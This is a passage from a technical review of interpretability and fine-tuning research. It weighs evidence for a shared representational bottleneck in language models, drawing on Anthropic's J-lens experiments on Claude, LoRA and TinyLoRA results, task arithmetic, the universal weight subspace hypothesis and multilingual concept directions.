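To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate without using the J-lens. For the intermediate "China", for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each vector into the part that 25 J-lens vectors can reproduce (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part explains only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

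A similar experiment tests what the model reports. Claude silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it, while the researchers try to replace that item with another, such as soccer with rugby. Here the J-space part explains a median of 6 to 7% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
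| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The naming column counts trials in which the new item was among the model's top five outputs, and the two-hop column counts trials in which the new answer ranked first.

The last row is the most informative about whether there is a bottleneck. Swapping the remainder has an effect of 28% on two-hop questions, but nearly all of it disappears when the researchers hold the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. So the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

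Part of the result follows from the method. The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, so the remainder must consist largely of activity that has little effect on what the model says. That could explain much of the naming column. It explains the two-hop column less well, because the vector for "ant" promotes the word "ant" and the model has to answer "6". The J-lens directions also seem to play a role in the model's normal operation, since "spider" is active before anyone intervenes, and removing the most active J-lens vectors brings two-hop accuracy close to zero.

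The swap also fails on about 39% of the questions. On those questions, the model may use another route, or a combination of single-word vectors may be a poor match for the concept it uses. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One edit, many questions

A bottleneck also has to serve many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues took several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and applied the same swap of "France" for "China" to each. Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also lists the currency. It argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

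The swap is good evidence for shared activation directions, which is one of the four claims about shared structure. It isn't evidence that a single component holds the country, because the swap covers every token position and a whole band of layers, so it could change several copies, provided they all lie along the same direction.

The effect is also much less general than the France example suggests. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of the 48 for number words.

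Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors of the number tokens. Under the second explanation, a shared channel could still exist that the J-lens captures only in part.

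The model's weights give some independent support for the idea that different tasks share a bottleneck. In the middle layers, an MLP block amplifies a J-lens vector roughly ten times as much as a random direction, but individual neurons' output directions get no such boost. Some attention heads also seem to specialize in copying J-lens vectors between positions. Gurnee and colleagues ranked middle-layer heads by how strongly they copy these vectors and how well they keep them distinct, and called the top 1% broadcast heads.

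They then ablated these heads and checked how many of the 25 highest-ranked words in the J-lens readout stayed in the top 25. In the worst-affected layers, 67% did, compared with 86% after ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Ablating these heads had a much larger effect on a test in which the researchers inject a concept while Claude reads the user's message and then ask whether it notices an implanted thought. Claude's rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

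So a few heads matter a lot for one kind of report, although most of the J-space's content remains without them. They sit at similar depths to the heads that carry function vectors, which suggests but doesn't establish that they are the same heads.

### How much fits through

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took about 25 vectors at a typical position. Together, these vectors explained less than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random vectors explain.

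The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, though, because related words appear together. After Claude reads the word "shark", the readout contains "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". To count ideas, the researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words ranked among the top 25. With unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became. That count pools all the middle layers, and a single layer held only one or two. With a list of animals, nearly all of them were present within the first few items, including animals Claude hadn't read yet. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

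In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) considered 25 suspiciously high. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop the theory of the human workspace that inspired Anthropic's experiments, put human working memory at three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of the same thing, and the list experiment, which Anthropic added later, supports them.

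Whether two contents compete for the space depends on what they are. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while keeping two unrelated things in mind. Two plain concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to $3^2 - 2$ overlapped much less: at tokens where one was present, the other appeared 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance. Adding the concept also reduced how often the answer appeared at all, from 95% to 72%. A running computation seems to need nearly all of the space, at least within a single token.

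Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into the human workspace. In response, Anthropic blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

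This threshold is real, but it is a weak argument for the J-space in particular, because the part of the activation outside the J-space develops the same abrupt switch somewhat later. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the system has a limited capacity but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of humans.

### What goes round the J-space

The experiments above concern tasks in which the J-space matters. Gurnee and colleagues put as much effort into finding tasks in which it doesn't. Because they found such tasks, the J-space can't be a bottleneck for the model as a whole.

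In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read the question. When asked for the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the text, although the swap should have made French look normal. Over eight passages, answers to questions about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and the detection of odd sentences barely changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it.

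The length of a line shows up in the J-lens only when Claude is asked about it. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at the right column, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. While it does this, the J-lens shows almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the break. When asked how long a line is, Claude answers 46, and numbers appear in the readout at 20 positions. The same swap then changes the answer to 65. If the question is which letter the count begins with, the swap changes the answer from "F" to "S".

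Even in arithmetic, some steps seem to happen outside the J-space. In the sum that starts with 4 + 17, Sonnet 4.5's J-space contains the result, 21, but swapping either the 4 or the 17 there for another number has essentially no effect. The first addition seems to happen elsewhere, and only its result enters the J-space.

A task can also depend on a J-lens vector at some layers but not at others. In one test, Claude was given a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and told to name either the country it described or a country it did not describe. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier J-space layers left Claude almost as able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

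### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on 14 tasks. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

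| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding answers in a passage, sentiment, judging grammar |
| Falls well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop reasoning, analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems, with written reasoning (much more robust) and without |

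The ablation harmed ordinary text prediction far less than it harmed two-hop reasoning. When predictions did change, the ablated model tended to write fluent but generic text that no longer seemed to reflect the topic or setting.

Most of the tasks that the model still does well after the ablation involve choosing among options or pointing to something in the text, while most of those it does worse require it to produce new words. Some of these losses could occur without any loss of reasoning. J-lens vectors also encode words that the model may say several tokens later, and the ablation spares only the likely next tokens, so it could make a sonnet or a translation worse by removing planned words. This can't easily explain why accuracy on two-hop questions falls almost to zero, because their answers are short.

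The mathematics results show another way a model can rely less on the J-space. If it writes down its intermediate steps, it can read them back from the text and doesn't have to hold them all in the J-space.

### A bottleneck for some tasks only

Nanda offers an efficiency argument for why a model would keep the language of a passage both in a form that the J-space swap changes and in a form that it doesn't. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, they need a consistent direction for it, much as the parts of a computer program need an agreed interface. But if one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, any direction will work. The model constantly chooses the next Spanish word, so training can build a dedicated route for that. It rarely has to name a Spanish-language author and then do something else with the name, so a common format is more useful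 there.

On this account, the J-space is a bottleneck for operations that the model has to combine on the spot. Information outside the J-space has little effect on these operations unless it enters the J-space first, and the J-space holds only a few ideas at once. A task with a dedicated route can bypass the J-space, even when it depends on the same fact as a task that uses it.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing, but these labels are less helpful than they look. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which side a new task will fall on.

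The evidence on simple factual recall is mixed. The paper lists one-step recall among the automatic tasks, and performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions holds up under the ablation, but performance on trivia questions without options does not. Completing "the capital of France is" requires only one fact, yet the swap to China redirects the answer almost every time.

### Objections to the lens and the layers

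Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, criticized the paper in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026). The essay is mostly a criticism of consciousness research, but some objections concern the J-space itself. According to the newsletter post *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel argues that Anthropic's definition of a workspace includes little beyond what naturally accompanies the ability to report something. Hoel also argues that the Jacobian adds nothing essential, because the older logit lens can do much the same thing.

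Gurnee and colleagues concede much of the second point, finding that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably and mainly in later layers. But removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate result disturbs the model's output on two-hop questions about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens direction, and J-lens swaps succeed more often than logit-lens swaps on all three Claude models.

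The overlap between the lenses makes the structure less likely to be an artifact of one method. It is only limited evidence for a bottleneck, though, because both methods translate activations into words through the same unembedding matrix and miss concepts that have no single-token name.

Hoel's criticism also applies to the layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors divides the network into three blocks. The J-space carries almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of the layers, abstract content in a long middle stretch, and a prediction of the next word in the last few. If this division doesn't appear in other models, it may be a peculiarity of Claude. Gurnee and colleagues say that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. They also can't tell whether the early layers lack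 meaningful content or the J-lens fails to read it.

### A replication on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested some of this on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the J-lens from only 25 prompts. The layer blocks appeared, but less cleanly. The middle stretch looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five blocks in the whole network.

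The J-lens worked well on multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, both for reading the hidden concept and for changing the output. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak positive effect. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to a mistake in the replication or a less capable model.

In the two-hop test, which matters most here, swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In Claude, the intermediate's earlier effect was the main reason to believe that the model takes two steps. Qwen lacks that evidence, so another explanation is possible. Given "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", a model might get from "champagne" to a general direction for French things and, in parallel, represent that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without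 "France" ever serving as a step. Swapping "France" for "China" would then work because it changes the general direction.

Nanda thinks this is what happened in Qwen, because the questions it could answer were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The review still concludes that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens is an imperfect way to read it, but finds the evidence for the finer claims about its properties unconvincing. That seems a fair reading of the Claude experiments. In Qwen, though, the replication gives much stronger evidence that the J-lens can read concepts than that reasoning has to pass through them. A better test would use questions that Qwen can answer but that don't pair such closely related words.

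## The case from fine-tuning: new tasks need few adjustable dimensions

Function vectors and the J-space both concern activity inside a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning researchers instead study how much of a model must change for it to learn a new task. Changing a tiny fraction is often enough, and some of them infer that many different tasks rely on one small structure.

### Training along random directions

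The usual measure of this fraction comes from work on small image classifiers. Ordinary training adjusts all $D$ weights of a network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, froze the starting weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. A fixed random matrix $P$, with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, turned this vector into a change to all the weights:

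$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Each number in $z$ moves all the weights together along one random direction. Li and colleagues repeated the training with longer vectors until the network reached 90% of the performance of full training, and they called the length at that point the intrinsic dimension. A network with about 199,000 weights needed about 750 numbers to reach this level at recognising handwritten digits. If $\theta_0$ is an already trained model, this length is the fine-tuning dimension of the new task.

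*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) brought the method to language models. Adjusting only 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, a model with about 355 million weights, to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That threshold is lenient, because about two thirds of the pairs in the test do match, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scores about 90%, the threshold is 81%, which is only about 60% of full fine-tuning's gain over always answering "yes".

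A low fine-tuning dimension means that good solutions are plentiful near the starting weights, which is nearly the opposite of a bottleneck. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and a task only requires them to satisfy ten independent linear equations. The solutions then form a 990-dimensional set, and adjusting the weights along almost any ten random directions is enough to reach it. If there were only one solution, a search along ten random directions would almost certainly miss it. A low dimension also doesn't show that two tasks share anything, since each could have its own ten equations.

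### Low-rank updates

Random projection is awkward for large models, because $P$ has as many rows as the model has weights. Most practitioners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

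*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning. On longer runs the lower ranks fell behind, starting with the lowest. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the model is rewarded for correct answers, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Rank 1 trains about 3 million numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

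Thinking Machines had expected this from an estimate of the information in the training signal. When a model learns to imitate a written solution, every token provides information. A reward for a right or wrong answer provides about one bit, however long the solution is. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the whole run provides at most about 320,000 bits, which an adapter with 3 million numbers can easily store. If this explanation is right, the size of the update depends on how much information the training provides, and is a poor guide to how much machinery the task uses.

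Results with larger datasets fit the same explanation. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of raw text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse. Full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit the rank, produced changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter.

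Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP blocks alone, even with about the same number of trained parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. If fine-tuning does work through a mechanism that many tasks share, that mechanism probably includes more than the attention heads that carry function vectors.

### Better reasoning from 13 numbers

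LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got round this limit with a method they call TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix, they compute the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions ordered by strength, and keep the two strongest pairs. These give the frozen matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. Training adds $U\Sigma M V^\top$ to the original matrix, with a small matrix in the middle:

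$$M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix, so training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Several weight matrices can share the same $v$, so training can adjust as few as one number for the whole model.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on maths problems using reinforcement learning. The table gives its scores as percentages. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 and AIME contain harder competition problems.

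| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, adjusting 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and adjusting 196 produced 87%. The headline result, 91% on GSM8K after training on that dataset, is harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues compare it with a score of 76% before training, but their table lists 88.2% for that model and 76% for a smaller one. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 3, so the harder tests are better evidence.

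Such small updates worked much less well when the model learned by imitating written solutions. On GSM8K, 13 numbers then gave 83%, and 120 numbers gave 84%, compared with 95% for 120 numbers and reinforcement learning. The type of model matters too. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems before, in which case there was less left to learn. (Larger models generally need fewer numbers.)

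Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that the update only changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether the same 13 numbers would help with other tasks.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If fine-tuning only makes small changes, it might be possible to combine the changes for different tasks. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They treated the weight-difference vector

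$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

as a representation of task $t$, with $\theta_t$ standing for the weights after fine-tuning. Adding several of these vectors to $\theta_0$, scaled by a suitable factor, gave one model that could perform several tasks. Subtracting a vector weakened a behaviour. For instance, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which then wrote less toxic text and remained about as fluent.

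Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and suggested that this is why they can be added without much interference. Since $n$ perpendicular vectors span $n$ dimensions, they can't all lie in a subspace with far fewer than $n$ dimensions. The finding therefore looks like evidence that different tasks use separate directions rather than a small common subspace.

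Adding the vectors still causes some interference between tasks. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, merged adapters for eight image-classification tasks. With simple addition, the merged model kept on average 64% of the specialised models' accuracy. It did nearly as well as the specialised model at recognising scenes, but kept only 41% of the specialised model's accuracy on house numbers. Their own method kept 83.5%, but it isn't really merging, because it stores separate coefficients for each task and has to be told which task it is being used for.

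### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Kaushik and colleagues mainly argue that networks with the same architecture, trained on different tasks, converge on a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer. This is a much bolder claim than any about merging. Their paper, first published in December 2025 and since revised, covers more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 Vision Transformer image classifiers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 Llama 3 models.

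The Mistral adapters, each trained on a different language task, illustrate the analysis best. It works as follows for one layer.

1. Take the matrix $A$ from each of the 500 adapters. Every adapter has rank 16, so each $A$ consists of 16 rows.
2. Stack all the rows into one matrix with 500 × 16 = 8,000 rows, and subtract the average row.
3. Find the principal directions of this matrix, ordered by how much of the variance they explain.
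4. Keep the top $k$ directions. In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer hold most of the information, according to the paper.
5. Do the same for $B$, and repeat for every layer.
6. To rebuild an adapter, project each of its rows onto the $k$ directions and keep only the resulting coefficients.

This procedure also shows how tasks can share a subspace even when their weight-difference vectors are perpendicular. Suppose two tasks have the updates $b_1a^\top$ and $b_2a^\top$, with $b_1$ perpendicular to $b_2$. The updates are perpendicular when each is treated as a single vector, but every row of both is a multiple of $a$. The subspace in the hypothesis contains individual rows, so many different updates can share it.

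For the same reason, using 16 directions compresses the adapters less than it sounds. A single rebuilt adapter matrix needs 16 coefficients for each of its 16 rows, or 256 numbers. With both $A$ and $B$, and one adapted matrix in each of the 31 layers that the paper summarises, each task would still need 15,872 numbers of its own.

The reported memory savings also suggest that the rebuilt models used more than 16 directions. For a layer of width 4,096, the original 8,000 rows contain 32.8 million numbers. Sixteen directions and their coefficients would need about 194,000, or about 170 times fewer, but Kaushik and colleagues report a 19-fold saving.

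### Rebuilding adapters for unseen tasks

A common subspace should also work for tasks that weren't used to find it. Kaushik and colleagues held out nine tasks, built the subspace from varying numbers of the other tasks' adapters, and projected the nine tasks' adapters onto it. They scored the resulting answers by their overlap with reference answers, with a maximum score of 100.

| Adapters used to find the subspace | Score on the nine held-out tasks |
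|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| None (original adapters) | 73.7 |

This is the best evidence in the paper. With 450 adapters, the projection loses only 1.4 points, so most of what matters in the new adapters lies in directions that the old ones also used. Directions left over from the decomposition did far worse, but this is weaker evidence because they are by definition the ones the adapters use least. The scores would be more informative alongside Mistral's score without an adapter, since Mistral may already do some of these tasks fairly well.

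The poor result with 50 adapters is also odd, because their 800 rows should be plenty to locate 16 dominant directions. The steady improvement up to 250 adapters is easier to explain if there are dozens or hundreds of useful directions.

Analysing $A$ and $B$ separately has two technical problems. First, as Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, the factors aren't unique. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ gives the same update as $B$ and $A$. The subspace therefore describes how training happens to store the updates. Analysing the product $BA$ would avoid this problem. Second, LoRA normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so if several runs start from the same random $A$, their final $A$ matrices will look alike for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

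In a further test, the researchers froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for a new task. RoBERTa adapters trained this way averaged 84.0 on six language tests, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. Vision Transformers with 10,000 trained parameters reached 90.1% on a 100-class image test, compared with 92.8% when all 86 million weights were trained. The method is useful for saving memory, but these results don't show that the shared directions are special, because RoBERTa could also learn along random ones. A fair test would compare the shared directions with the same number of random directions.

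### Models with a common starting point

Most of the evidence can't show that networks arrive at the same subspace from different starting points, as the word "universal" suggests. All 500 Mistral adapters start from the same model. Kaushik and colleagues describe the Vision Transformers as having varied initialisations, and in one figure as randomly initialised, but their appendix lists them as fine-tuned models from a public repository, many with the same base model in their names. If hundreds of models are slight variations on one set of weights, a decomposition will find that they have a lot in common.

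The tasks can also be less varied than the number of models suggests. Many of the GPT-2 models come from a single account and are versions of one tool, trained on data from different software projects.

The revised paper does include networks trained separately from scratch. Using nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, the researchers left out one model at a time, found the directions shared by the rest, and rebuilt the missing model from those directions. When they kept enough directions to explain 80% of the variance, the rebuilt models' accuracy averaged 77.9% across five datasets, compared with 81.0% for the originals. When they kept only enough to explain 60%, average accuracy fell to 56.7%.

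However, they applied the method to individual image filters. A 3 by 3 filter has nine numbers, so it has at most nine directions to find, and a 1 by 1 filter has only one. Two unrelated networks could share most of a nine-dimensional space simply because useful image filters tend to be smooth. That regularity is real, but it is weak evidence that separately trained language models share a few directions out of thousands.

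### What the theorem proves

Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about convergence to the shared subspace, and it is easy to mistake it for a proof that the subspace exists. The theorem describes each task by its ideal predictor $f_t^\star$, treated as a vector in a space of functions. Averaging over all possible tasks gives an operator

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[f_t^\star \otimes f_t^\star\right],$$

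which plays the role of a covariance matrix. Its top $k$ eigenvectors define the true shared subspace, with projector $P_k$. A researcher who has only $T$ imperfectly trained models computes an estimate $\tilde P_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most

$$\|\tilde P_k - P_k\| \le \frac{2}{\gamma_k}\left(c_1B^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_2/\delta)}{T}} + 2B\bar\eta + \overline{\eta^2}\right).$$

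Here $B$ limits the size of the predictors, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\bar\eta$ and $\overline{\eta^2}$ are the averages of the models' training errors and squared training errors. The gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th eigenvalues is $\gamma_k$. More models and better training make the estimate more accurate, and a larger gap makes it more stable.

The theorem doesn't require the tasks to have much in common. It would apply even to 1,000 tasks whose predictors are all perpendicular, with 16 of them slightly larger than the rest. With enough models, a researcher could find those 16 directions, but they would explain only about 2% of the variation. Whether a few directions explain most of the variation has to be tested empirically.

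The theorem also concerns predictors, while the experiments decompose weights. The revised paper connects the two for a linear approximation of a network. It adds a second theorem, which states that two networks trained separately on the same kind of data will end up with similar weight subspaces. Unlike the first, this theorem addresses why a common subspace might arise, but it assumes that training aligns each layer's weights with the main directions of the layer's inputs. The researchers call this the "substantive modeling assumption" and say that proving it for nonlinear networks in general remains an open problem.

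### Low rank in the model's outputs

A related finding doesn't depend on weights or fine-tuning at all. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, treat a model as a black box that assigns probabilities to text. They build a large table with one row for each prompt $h$. Each column stands for a continuation $f$ followed by a possible next token $z$, and the entry is

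$$L[z \mid h \circ f] = \log \Pr[z \mid h \circ f] - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'}\log \Pr[z' \mid h \circ f],$$

where $h \circ f$ is the prompt followed by the continuation and $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. A row therefore records how the model would respond to many possible futures of one prompt. If the table has low rank, a short list of numbers about the prompt is enough to predict all of those responses.

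The tests used tables with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, mainly with the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. In a wide range of open models, a low-rank table was a good approximation, and the error curve stayed much the same as the table grew. The softmax bottleneck doesn't explain this, because it limits the rank of only the next-token table, and adding continuations could have raised the rank far above that limit. The structure is absent when training starts and appears early in pretraining, so the model learns it.

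Golowich and colleagues generated a coherent continuation of a target prompt without ever giving the model that prompt. They wrote the target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then combined the model's predictions after those prompts with the same weights, one token at a time.

The table is only approximately low rank, with no clear point at which the useful components stop. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent component, fall off roughly as $i^{-0.54}$. If that held for 10,000 components, the first 100 would account for about 60% of the table's total squared size and the first 500 for about three quarters.

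This finding bears more directly on whether there is a bottleneck than the fine-tuning results do, because it concerns what a prompt passes on to later text. Golowich and colleagues prove that tables of exactly low rank correspond to a simple recurrent model, which carries a short vector from token to token and applies a linear transformation to it at each step. So a narrow channel could produce such tables, but a transformer could also produce them through many parallel routes. Some of the low-rank structure may also come from language itself. If most continuations depend on a limited number of facts about the preceding text, such as its topic, language and style, any model that predicts text well should show this structure.

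### From few changes to few computations

The 13-parameter experiment shows most clearly that small updates don't imply a shared bottleneck. Thirteen numbers in 16-bit format take up 26 bytes, one more than the prompt "Let's think step by step." That prompt can also improve a model's answers to maths problems, though it contains no arithmetic. The 13 numbers must be selecting or strengthening abilities already in the frozen weights, much as a function vector selects a task that later layers can perform.

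The update is also spread across the model's 196 adapted weight matrices, with each of the 13 numbers affecting about 15 of them. The computation then runs through all of the layers and billions of weights. A small update can change a very large computation, and the size of the update doesn't show how many routes that computation uses.

Fine-tuned models may share weight subspaces because they start from the same base model. When a layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by its matrix $W$, the gradient for that input is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$, so over a whole dataset the rows of the update are combinations of the layer's inputs, at least before the optimiser rescales them. If the base model's activity varies mainly along a few directions, as Oskin measured in small models, fine-tuning on almost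 any text will change the weights mainly along those directions.

The subspace would then reflect how the base model represents text, regardless of what the new tasks require. Because it would result from shared activation directions, it shouldn't count as independent evidence for a bottleneck. Fine-tuning the same model on scrambled answers could test this explanation. If those adapters also fell into the "universal" subspace, the subspace couldn't be specific to useful learning.

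There is also some evidence that models can learn without the shared directions. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has on average only 0.4% of its squared length in any given 16-dimensional subspace. The random projections of Aghajanyan and colleagues must therefore have changed RoBERTa almost entirely outside any such subspace, yet the model still learned most of the task. RoBERTa is an older model, however, and the test was easy. The same experiment on Mistral would block any change along the shared directions and measure how many of the 500 tasks the model could still learn.

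## The case from universal directions: languages, topics and models represent concepts alike

Fine-tuned models may share weight subspaces because their base model's activity runs along a few common directions, so those directions need examining too. Many researchers think that one direction, or one region of activation space, represents a concept wherever it comes up. That could mean in any language, on any topic or in any model, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a truth direction that works for both geography and chemistry in one model may have no counterpart in another. Two models can also represent French alike without either using the same directions for French and English.

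### English words in the middle of Chinese text

About 90% of Llama 2's training data was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model handles other languages by way of English. In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur", so the right next token is the Chinese character for "flower". They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could apply the logit lens at every layer and read off the probability of the word in each language.

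In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and spiked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also appeared on fill-in-the-blank questions written entirely in Chinese, which required no translation.

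Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They think this is more likely than the model translating into English, working out the answer, and translating back. The logit lens can only display words, so it would show a language-neutral concept as whichever word is nearest.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this from models trained on other mixes of languages. In Baichuan 2, whose main training language is Chinese, activations in the middle layers are closer to Chinese even when the input is English. In BLOOM, which has a more balanced mix, no language dominates the middle layers, and the nearest tokens are mostly meaningless symbols. Yet in BLOOM too, an English sentence and its Chinese translation have more similar activations than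 unrelated sentences do, especially in the middle layers. A common representation therefore doesn't have to be based on English.

### Using English to change Spanish and Chinese output

Translations could have similar activations without the model using the similarity. To test whether Llama 3 uses it, Wu and colleagues subtracted the model's middle-layer activation for "Bad" from the one for "Good", then added the difference to its activations while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. Adding the difference made the continuations more positive, and subtracting it made them more negative. The difference vector from English worked about as well as one made from the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad", and it reduced fluency only slightly.

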